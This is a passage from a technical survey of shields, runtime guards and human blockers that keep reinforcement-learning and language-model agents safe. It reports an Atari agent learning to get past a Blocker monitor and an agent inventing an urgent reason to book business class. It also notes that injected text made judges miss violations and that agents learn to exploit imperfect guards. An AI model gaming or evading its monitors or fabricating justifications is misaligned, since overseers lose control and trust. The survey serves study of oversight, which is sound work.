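Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available and that the agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards. Both guarantees hold if the agent starts in the winning region, because each allowed action keeps it there.

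They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, the action would create a chance of a violation that no later choice could remove. Shielding also preserves a learning algorithm's convergence guarantees, because the shield and the environment together form another ordinary decision problem. For these guarantees to hold, the shield's way of replacing actions must not change over time, and the agent may need to observe the shield's state.

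These results are much stronger than a limit on average cost. They cover a zero-accident requirement, which the zero-duality-gap theorem does not, and they apply from the first step of training. But they assume the model includes everything the environment can do. If the environment makes a move the model excludes, the agent wins the game by definition, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Learning behind a shield

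The table summarises the experiments. The last row comes from the 2018 conference version, in which Alshiekh and colleagues replaced the video game Seaquest with a maze like Pac-Man's.

| Task | Rule | Time to compute shield | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 seconds | Faster learning |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds | Faster learning, but often a suboptimal path |
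| Simulated car | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | Faster learning and no crashes |
| Seaquest submarine | Surface before oxygen runs out, and don't surface early without divers | – | Same score, no violations |
| Hot-water tank | The rule above | Under 1 second | Same final policy, reached much sooner |
| Pac-Man-like maze | No contact with the ghost | Under 7 seconds | Cleared the maze from the first episode |

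The unshielded car still crashed at the end of training. On the 9×9 grid, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, much like the robot ant whose fixed penalty for cost was too high.

Part of the speed-up comes from extra learning signals. When the shield corrects an action, the agent can update its estimates for both the proposed and the replacement action, and if it proposes a ranked list of three actions, it can make up to four updates in one step. Another part comes from the knowledge in the model. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while another drone tried to hit it. The shielded drone learned in a fraction of the time because the shield handled the hard part, avoiding the other drone. The faster learning therefore depends partly on the designer's work, which these comparisons don't count.

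The tasks were also small, and in the grid experiments the model matched the environment exactly. The experiments show that the construction works, but not how it performs when the model is wrong.

### Allowing a small risk

The four-level tank with the two-step hold has no perfectly safe strategy, but it may still be quite safe. If the valve opens at level 1, the tank overflows only if the level rises by 2 twice in a row. If each such rise has a 1% chance, this happens once in 10,000 times. An absolute shield can't use these probabilities, because it treats every possible move as equally serious.

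Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, add probabilities to the model. For each action, a program called a model checker computes the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could still achieve after taking it. The shield allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

A δ of 1 allows only the safest actions, and a δ of 0 allows everything. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk. If the safest action has a risk of 0.1%, the limit is 0.2%, and if it has a risk of 10%, the limit is 20%. The safest action is always within the limit, so the shield never blocks every action. However, if one action has no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action that carries even a small risk.

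Jansen and colleagues estimate the other agents' behaviour by counting their moves in small training environments. They also leave rewards out of the safety model. If an agent can collect 30 items once each, there are about a billion combinations of collected items, and none of them affects whether it collides with something. Leaving rewards out made the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller in their experiments. On Pac-Man and a warehouse robot task, shielded agents needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes and had fewer violations than unshielded ones.

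Koenighofer and colleagues use an absolute threshold instead. An action is safe if the risk of an accident within the next h steps can still be kept to ε or less. The horizon h matters because an agent that runs forever with a small chance of an accident at every step will almost certainly have one eventually. They tested this on a drone flying between buildings in wind, with h = 20 and ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. The shield with ε = 0 made the drone fly all the way around the buildings, which lowered its final reward. The other two shields, which allowed some risk, led to faster learning and a higher reward than either the strict shield or no shield.

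Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a threshold on each decision doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose action B has an 8% chance of an accident, action A has none, and the limit is 10% over four steps. Taking B once is within the limit. But if the shield calculates the risk at each step as if the agent will take A from then on, it allows B every time. An agent that takes B all four times has a 28% chance of an accident.

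Recording the risk already taken would solve this, much as *Saute RL* keeps a cost budget in the state. Koenighofer and colleagues say that such policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) returns to the question of guarantees, so research on it is still active.

### Looking ahead while running

Solving the game in advance requires covering every state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) describes a shield that checks only the robot's current state. The shield needs a backup policy that can bring the robot to a safe resting point, such as a standstill for a car or hovering in place for a quadcopter.

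1. It simulates the action that the learned policy proposes.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the backup policy reaches a safe resting point without an accident on the way, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 22 metres from a wall, and can stop within 10 metres. Each step lasts half a second, and the learned policy proposes keeping the same speed. The car would be 17 metres from the wall after one step and 12 metres after two, so the shield allows both. A third step would leave only 7 metres, so the shield applies the brakes instead. The policy regains control once the car is slow enough that the policy's next proposed action would leave enough room to stop.

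The car stays safe because each state it enters has already passed the check, so the backup policy works from there if the next proposal fails. The proof assumes that the car starts at a safe resting point, that its dynamics are known and not random, and that it sees obstacles accurately. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the approach to random dynamics.

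A backup policy that only brakes can waste a lot of time. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses a planner to search for the most rewarding backup actions, and uses the original backup policy to check that every state along the way is recoverable.

### When the model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model of unsafe actions the main downside of their method. They argue that the model is unavoidable because without one nobody could know which actions to allow. In the four-level tank without the hold, the shield allows the valve to open at level 2. If the level can in fact rise by 3, the tank can overflow.

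A designer can guard against this by including more possible moves in the model, but then the shield blocks more actions and may leave none. The designer can also learn the model from data, but this works less well for rare events. If an opponent makes a dangerous move once in 10,000 steps, a record of 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of missing it. The simple counts that Jansen and colleagues use would then give the move a probability of zero. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for software agents, avoids zeros by adding a small constant to every transition that the experts' rules don't exclude, but the size of that constant is a guess about how likely the rare event is.

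*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) combines look-ahead with a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty, and it guarantees safety with high probability. Its checks take up most of the training time if they run at every step. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a model automatically from the program that simulates the environment, so designers don't have to write one. This helps in simulation, where the program already contains the environment's rules.

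Size is a further limit. According to Koenighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

### Observing the state and writing the rule

A shield can enforce a rule only if it can determine the agent's state. In the Seaquest experiment, the learning agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of divers directly from the simulator. A robot's shield has no simulator to read and must rely on sensors. If the small tank's sensor can be wrong by one level, a first reading of 2 could mean the true level is 1, 2 or 3. The valve must open at 1 and close at 3, so neither opening nor closing it is certain to be safe.

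When the agent sees only part of the state, computing the best policy is hard and in some cases impossible. Koenighofer and colleagues report that conservative shields, which allow only some of the safe actions, still work on non-trivial examples. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) assumes that sensor readings are noisy. Its shields adjust the policy according to the probability that each action is safe, instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe. This lets them handle realistic sensors, but without certainty that an action is safe.

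The rule itself must also be precise. For a self-driving car, Alshiekh and colleagues give the examples of staying in lane, stopping at red lights and obeying the speed limit. They leave subtler aims, such as driving smoothly, to the learner. This division is sensible when the worst outcomes are easy to define, as collisions are. Many of the harms that crowdworkers judged for Safe RLHF, such as hate speech, have no comparable definition in terms of a few measurable variables. A person could block actions without a formal rule, but would have to watch the agent.

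### Caution that depends on the shield

An agent that trains behind a shield may not learn to avoid proposing unsafe actions. If it receives the reward for the shield's replacement action, its best policy can include unsafe proposals, because the shield always corrects them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore say that the shield must stay on after training. It must also stay on if the agent is penalized for unsafe proposals, because penalties don't guarantee that the final policy avoids them all.

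Penalties meant to teach caution had mixed effects. On the 9×9 grid, a robot with penalties and a ranking of three actions did well. On the 15×9 grid, only the robot with a ranking of three actions and no penalties found the best path.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, trained a language model to repair faults in a simulated power grid, using a safety check that tests each proposed action on a copy of the simulator. They trained the model with several different rewards and then ran it without the check. Only the reward based on the overload on each power line separately left the model better than the untrained one, with a score of 0.844 against 0.778. This is a single simulated task, but it suggests that training often fails to teach an agent caution that doesn't depend on the check, though it can teach some if the reward is detailed enough.

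This may not matter if the shield always stays on, but it does if someone runs the same policy without the shield or in a place the shield's model doesn't cover. Koenighofer and colleagues add that an agent may need to experience some unsafe states to understand its task, and a strict shield prevents this.

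## Shields for language-model agents

The shields for tanks and drones need a finite model of the environment and a precise rule about a few measured variables. An agent that handles customer orders has neither. Its environment consists of a conversation, several databases and other people's software, and nobody can list every state. But its actions are easier to inspect than a robot's, because each one is a tool call with a name and arguments, and a guard can read the call before it runs. Many company rules also concern the sequence of calls, such as identifying the customer before opening an order, and a program can check that sequence without a model of the customer.

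### Rules about order

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a guard called Agent-C on this idea. Their tests use τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. In one task, the customer wants to return a camera and gives an order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity first, but an agent under an earlier guard, DynaGuard, opened the order straight away and disclosed its details. Opening an order is an ordinary action, and it was wrong here only because the agent had skipped the identity check.

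Developers write Agent-C's rules in a small formal language. A rule can require one call to come before another or to follow it, and it can set a condition on every use of a tool. Conditions can refer to a call's arguments, to the outputs of earlier calls, and to facts that the guard looks up in a database, such as who owns an order. Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. The identity rule becomes roughly

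for every step t: if the call at t opens order o, then at some earlier step t′ < t the agent looked up a user, and that user owns o

Agent-C also keeps a trace, which lists every call so far with its arguments, its output and the relevant database facts at the time. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and runs Z3, a solver that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. Z3 looks for a continuation of the run that satisfies all the rules. If the agent's first call opens order 17, no such continuation exists, because the agent had to look up the order's owner first, so Agent-C rejects the call. If the agent has already looked up the owner, a valid continuation exists and Agent-C allows the call.

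This test is weaker than the one in a classical shield, which allows an action only if the agent can keep the rule whatever the environment does. Suppose every hotel reservation must be followed by a confirmation, and a confirmation requires an approved payment. Agent-C lets the agent reserve a room because the bank could approve the payment. If the bank declines, the agent can no longer satisfy the rules. A classical shield would block the reservation, but such strictness would make most agents useless, since almost any outside system can refuse a request.

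### Checking a call as the model writes it

1. The model writes the name of a tool.
2. It writes the arguments one at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, such as a word where the tool needs a number, Agent-C deletes only that argument and the model tries again.
3. Agent-C fetches the database facts that the rules for this tool mention, and runs the solver.
4. If the solver finds a compliant continuation, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool name, and the model writes another call.
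5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message, which the model sees before its next attempt.

Any result other than a compliant continuation counts as a rejection, so a solver that runs out of time blocks the call.

Deleting part of a call requires access to the model's token probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models don't provide these in full, so with those models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, Agent-C completed 42% of the shop tasks when it deleted only part of a call and 37% when it discarded the whole call. Partial deletion also needed up to 54% fewer output tokens.

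Kamath and colleagues prove that an accepted call never turns a compliant trace into a non-compliant one, and that every run that ends normally has complied throughout. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. It also takes the rules as given, so the guarantee does not cover any rule the developer forgot.

### Conformance and completed tasks

The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent followed all the rules, and the percentage in which it also completed the task. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call against the written policy. AgentSpec is a framework for hand-written rules, and Kamath and colleagues translated the same policies into it.

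| Agent and guard | Shop: rules kept | Shop: completed | Airline: rules kept | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no guard | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no guard | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
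| GPT-5, no guard | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |

The 100% conformance figures follow from the design, because Agent-C enforces the same policies that define conformance. An agent that did nothing would also break no rules. The completion figures are more informative, and Agent-C raised them. This is partly because a run that breaks a rule never counts as completed, so the unguarded Qwen3-32B could complete at most 37.7% of the shop tasks. Agent-C turned many of the rule-breaking runs into successful ones by making the model try again. The stronger models gained only a few points.

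Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal, such as a refund to a different account from the one that paid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the harmful thing in 29% of these tasks without a guard and in none with Agent-C. With Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

### Hand-written rules, forecasts and manuals

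AgentSpec, an earlier system that shares several authors with ProbGuard, uses rules made up of a trigger, a condition and a response, such as blocking the call. The conditions can depend on earlier calls and their results, and the checks are deterministic, but Kamath and colleagues point out that AgentSpec comes with no proof that an agent will comply with the rules. ShieldAgent, a related guard, attaches probabilities to its rules for cases where it is unclear whether a rule applies.

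Guards of this kind can act too late, for example when a collision is already unavoidable. ProbGuard, by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, is meant to forecast violations instead. Experts choose a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and mark the unsafe combinations. The software then counts how often the agent moved from one combination to another in recorded runs, and uses these counts to build a Markov chain, a table of transition probabilities.

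Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. At each step, it returns with probability 60%, stays away with probability 30%, and a fire starts with probability 10%. If a return counts as safe, the chance of a fire is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or about 14%, so the chance of staying safe is about 86%. A guard that requires at least a 90% chance of safety would intervene now, before a fire starts.

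In household tasks, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% when it prompted the agent to reconsider, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the guard. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with prompting. In driving scenarios, the warnings came up to 16 seconds before a violation, at a threshold that raised no false alarms. ProbGuard's statistical guarantee limits how far its learned table of probabilities may be from the true values, but does not limit what the agent does. A new version of the language model may also behave differently enough to make the table wrong.

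*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the written manuals that companies already have. One language model translates the manual into temporal-logic rules and conditions on call arguments. Another writes test runs and labels them as compliant or not, and the two revise their work until the rules and labels agree or the process reaches its limit. MENTOR then builds a game between agent and environment from the temporal-logic rules, as the original shields did. At each point in the game, it marks the calls that would break the manual and those that make progress on an open duty, something the agent must still do before it may finish.

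In MENTOR's running example, an agent has to book a trip from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the user has an urgent reason and economy is full. An unguarded agent often requests business class, gets a refusal, and invents an urgent reason. MENTOR blocks the first request and suggests the same booking in economy. It also blocks the agent from ending the task while the booking is still open.

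The suggestions help a good deal. Anand and colleagues measure the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. On a set of shop tasks, the suggestions raised this probability from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On banking tasks, they raised it from 0% to 76% for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Anand and colleagues did not test Agent-C, whose code they said was not yet available.

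| Guard | Source of the rules | What it tracks | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Developers write them formally | All past calls and outputs, with selected database facts | Every run that ends normally keeps the written rules |
| AgentSpec | Developers write triggers and conditions | Earlier calls and results that a rule mentions | Deterministic checks, without a proof of compliance |
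| ProbGuard | Experts define unsafe states, and software learns the transitions | Current yes-or-no facts | A statistical limit on the error of the learned model |
| MENTOR | A language model translates a manual | Position in the game, open duties and past results | Exact checks of the translated rules |

MENTOR's checks are exact only if its inputs are right. A language model turns the user's request and free-text tool outputs into labels, such as "500 km or more", and a wrong label has the same effect as a faulty sensor in the water tank. Anand and colleagues also say their translation process doesn't guarantee correct rules, and that weaker models did it poorly. Translation worked better for Kamath and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote Agent-C rules from the shop's policy, and these gave the same results as hand-written rules in a test of one agent on one benchmark.

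### What a gate can enforce

These guards all depend on stopping an action before it happens, which limits the rules they can enforce. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out those limits. (This is Shawn Ray of Carnegie Mellon University, not the Ray of Safety Gym.) In the paper, a gate sees each proposed action and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. An action cannot be undone once it has gone through. A perfect gate prevents every violation of the rule without interfering with any run that would have kept it.

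Ray proves that, given reliable answers to every yes-or-no question the gate needs, a perfect gate exists for a rule if and only if two conditions hold. Any violation must happen at a definite step and be impossible to repair afterward, and the gate must have enough memory to tell at every step whether the run is still good. The rule "No emails after the user revokes access" meets the first condition because the violation happens when the forbidden email is sent.

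A gate that must allow or block each action as soon as the agent proposes it can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." If the gate allows a payment, the agent may never confirm it, and if the gate blocks the payment, it may stop a run that would have included the confirmation. A system that could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. The designer can also replace the rule with a stricter one that requires confirmation before payment.

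The same limit applies to duties in Agent-C and MENTOR. Agent-C can refuse to count a run as properly finished while a required call is missing, but it can't force the model to make that call. In one of its test setups, MENTOR stops holding an agent back after 25 calls even if duties remain open.

Ray also asks whether software can check a set of rules before anyone uses it, for instance to find rules that can never block anything. No program can do this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A program can do it if counters only rise and the rules compare them with fixed numbers. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient and the rule about identifying a customer first both fit this restriction.

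### Guards that have to judge

Some questions, such as whether an email contains private information, are matters of judgement with no reliable answer. A guard that relies on a learned judge to answer them will sometimes miss a violation and sometimes block a harmless action. Ray shows that, for a single decision, the best possible trade-off between these errors depends only on the information available to the judge, so adding layers that use the same information can't improve on it.

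A developer can use examples of known violations to set the judge's threshold so that the risk stays below a target. If a run has 20 steps and the target is a 1% chance of an unsafe run, Ray's method allows a miss rate of at most 0.05% per step. The standard calculation needs at least 1,999 example violations to certify that rate, even if the judge catches every one. With fewer examples, only a threshold that blocks everything qualifies.

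Ray ran into this problem in his own test. He scored 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were violations, and used half of them to set the threshold. To meet a target of 5%, every judge had to block every instruction. At 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. As with the tail objectives, the rarer the failure a developer wants to rule out, the more examples of it the developer needs.

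The guarantee also assumes that violations that occur in use resemble the examples. Text that an attacker places in the judge's input breaks this assumption, and in Ray's tests such text made 8 of 11 judges miss more violations. He proposes setting a stricter threshold with a margin for such attacks, but this works only if someone can verify how large the margin must be.

The simplest guards of this sort are classifiers around chat models. One classifier scores the user's message before it reaches the model, another scores the answer before it reaches the user, and the system withholds text that scores above a threshold. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. These classifiers don't model what happens next. This matters little in a chat, where the episode ends with the answer, but it matters more for an agent, because a sequence of harmless messages can add up to a harmful result. Classifiers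 also cover harms for which nobody can write an exact rule, such as hate speech, and an agent can have both a classifier and a check on the order of its calls.

### Testing rules on recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how well general rules catch real attacks. They applied monitors to recorded runs from three benchmarks, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, and ran no agents themselves. In AgentDojo, attackers place text in an email or web page to divert an agent from its task. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. R-Judge contains agent records labelled as safe or unsafe.

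Five rules required approval before risky actions, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information outside. The monitors raised an alarm in 71.8% of the STAC chains, 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, and 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks they caught 97% of the attacks but also flagged 79% of the legitimate runs, so a bank that blocked on every alarm would stop most of its agents' ordinary work.

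Three independently built monitoring programs flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so the choice of program wasn't the problem. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the problem to the records. AgentDojo contains no approvals, so the condition "approved earlier" never held, and the rules flagged every action of a risky type. An alarm came before the harmful call in only 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, at that call in 18%, and never in 30%.

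More specific rules did better where the records held the information needed to check them. For example, a rule might require that a payee come from a trustworthy source. An attacker can undermine a naive version by planting text that looks like such a source, but a rule that accepts only the result of the actual lookup closed this gap without extra false alarms. Developers should therefore record approvals, times and sources as separate events that the text the agent reads can't alter. Agent-C had already taken a step in this direction with a tool that only records the user's approval in the trace.

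### Blocked steps and finished tasks

Recorded runs without a guard can't show how an agent would react to one, however many runs there are. Ray gives the example of two agents that behave identically without a guard. When a guard blocks an action, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation.

He also tested this with live agents on AgentDojo. A guard that used a small judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the guard, and 5 succeeded only with it. Though few, these five cases show that a guard can lead an agent into a failure it would otherwise have avoided.

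*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one study of agents on τ-bench in which guards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. This is plausible because, if each unsafe attempt has a 6% chance of getting through, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 46% chance of getting at least one through. Dantas and colleagues call the loss the verifier tax, and they warn that the evidence for it comes from a single study that nobody has replicated.

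With Agent-C, by contrast, completion rose on the same benchmark. The difference probably lies in what happens after a call is blocked. Agents under DynaGuard often stalled. In one run described by Anand and colleagues, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row because its judge wrongly required the user's confirmation even for looking up information. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect on their simulated power grid, where repairs take several steps. When the guard accepted only actions that removed every fault at once, none of 21 recovery attempts succeeded. When it also accepted partial repairs that did not overload new lines or make any overloaded line much worse, all 21 succeeded.

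### Guards during training

Agent-C, MENTOR, ProbGuard and AgentSpec guard a finished agent as it runs, and their developers tested them without changing the language model's weights. Of the guards described here, only SiLR, the power-grid system of Zhou and colleagues, also ran during reinforcement learning, where its verdicts supplied the reward. As the previous section described, only the most detailed reward improved the model when the guard was off. Models trained on the two simpler rewards did worse than the untrained one, which suggests that they had learned to rely on the guard.

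The original shields protected a learning agent from the first step of training onward. A guard used only after training provides no protection during training, which matters if a language model practises with real tools or an internet connection. It also does not make the model itself more cautious.

Using a guard during training is risky, at least if the guard makes mistakes. Suppose a judge misses 1% of unsafe calls, and unsafe shortcuts finish tasks faster. Of 10,000 unsafe attempts, about 100 get through and earn a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever got them past the judge. An exact check on the order of calls doesn't have this weakness, but the model can still learn to exploit a missing rule. Guards can also slow training. Agent-C adds two and a half minutes per task, which may be acceptable for a single customer, but a training run repeats the delay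 over many thousands of episodes.

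## Exploring without accidents: human blockers and safe sets

Most safeguards on language-model agents take effect only after training, by which time the agent may already have done harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes harm during learning as the problem of safe exploration.

Exploring in a video game risks at worst a lost life or a low score, but a robot helicopter that tries the wrong thing may hit the ground, and other machines may get stuck in a state they can't leave. The usual exploration rules, which act at random or favour untried actions, ignore this difference. More sophisticated exploration could be worse, because an agent that follows one bad plan for a long time can do more damage than one that makes scattered random moves.

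Engineers often avoid the problem by programming a reflex, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. It is unlikely to work for an agent that runs a power grid, where the number of possible failures is very large.

Still, a little prior knowledge can make exploration much safer. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know almost nothing about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. Methods for safe exploration differ mainly in where this prior knowledge comes from.

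### A person who blocks

In the experiments in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watching the agent supplied the knowledge of which actions to avoid. *Trial without Error* defines a catastrophic action as one that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a learner driver may go too slowly but may never hit a pedestrian. The overseer doesn't have to write this down as a rule, as the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues require.

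1. The agent proposes an action. If the overseer judges it catastrophic, they substitute a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward.
2. The software stores every situation and proposed action, along with whether the overseer blocked it.
3. After about four and a half hours, the team pauses the game and trains a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions.
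4. The Blocker takes over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training and stays on from then on.

The team set the Blocker's threshold low enough to avoid missing any catastrophes, which caused some false alarms. Two of the researchers acted as overseers and slowed the games down so they could react in time.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the team declared some. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 of them in each game.

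| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

The agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that the team had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

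These catastrophes were easy to prevent because the overseer could stop each one at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, since the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

### Why the penalty alone did not work

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but could still carry out the action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so a few catastrophes should have been enough to teach the agents to avoid them. The number of catastrophes fell substantially, but the rate never seemed to reach zero in any of the games.

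In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophes because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old lessons as it learns new ones. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking one catastrophic action still fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. With learning on, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped when the team switched learning off and made the agent always take its most probable action.

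An agent that avoids a danger stops collecting examples of it, and so may forget to avoid it. The Lagrange multiplier has a related weakness, since it falls during batches that happen to contain no accidents. A Blocker with frozen weights can't forget in this way.

### The top corner of the screen

Learning agents often find an exploit in Road Runner: they die at the right moment to repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more points than on the unfamiliar Level 2. The Blocker was supposed to prevent this, and an early version did for about 16 million frames. Then the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The team saw on video that the agent ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed to recognise the danger because this position looked so different from its training examples.

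The agent tried many things at random and learned to repeat the one that got past the Blocker, without planning to deceive it. A language model can learn to do the same when it trains with an imperfect judge of its tool calls.

To repair the Blocker, the team checked its 20,000 frames of training data, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained it. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20, to the 0.0001 in the table. At that rate, 16 million frames would still contain about 1,600 deaths. The corrected Blocker may also have gaps that longer training would have revealed.

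### How the labour grows

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120. The ratio ρ was low because an untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to about 100,000. The last row of the table extends the formula to a rarer event.

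| Catastrophic observations | Watching time for 120 examples |
|---|---|
| 1 in 166 (untrained Pong agent) | 4.4 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 (Pong agent that already avoids the zone) | 110 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 years |

These times assume that someone watches around the clock. At eight hours a day, the 110 days become almost a year. The better the agent already behaves, the longer it takes to build a Blocker for its remaining mistakes. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and the team estimated that overseeing it would take a year or more. They concluded that their version of the method would not scale to such games, let alone to richer environments.

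They suggest several ways to save human labour. An agent could look for catastrophes on purpose early on, perhaps after practising in a simulator, which lowers ρ. The overseer could also take breaks while the agent stays in familiar territory, but then the software must reliably recognise when the agent is about to leave it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already described this difficulty and noted that the agent needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

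### Keeping a way back

An agent can avoid some catastrophes without having seen examples of them if it visits only states it can return from. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a novice learning to fly a model helicopter by lifting it slightly, putting it down again, and staying low enough that switching off the engine would still land it safely. Most exploration algorithms instead assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually recover from any mistake, which is not true if the helicopter crashes.

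Under their definition, someone recalls the agent at a random time, and an exploration policy is safe at level δ if some return policy would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ. The agent must be able to choose that return policy using only what it knows. Suppose a valley has a single exit, equally likely to be in the north or the south, and a rover that tries the wrong end gets stuck. The rover has only a 50% chance of getting home, even though an exit exists.

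Finding out whether any policy meets this condition is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. Their algorithm first finds the best policy for returning, then solves a constrained Markov decision process that rewards exploration and keeps the estimated chance of returning above δ.

They tested it on elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with a simulated rover that could climb slopes of at most 5 degrees. The table shows how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed in 15,000 steps.

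| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the rovers with a safety requirement, those allowed more risk learned more, but few people would accept a 30% chance of losing a real rover. A guaranteed return was impossible on this terrain.

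### Growing a safe region

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adds the requirement that every step along the way be safe. The agent must start in a place it knows is safe. It doesn't know in advance which other places are safe, but it can measure safety where it stands, and it must assume that safety changes gradually from one place to the next.

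A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unvisited points from nearby measurements, supplies the estimates and their margins of error. If l(s) is the lowest plausible safety value at a visited place s, then another place s′ counts as safe when

l(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

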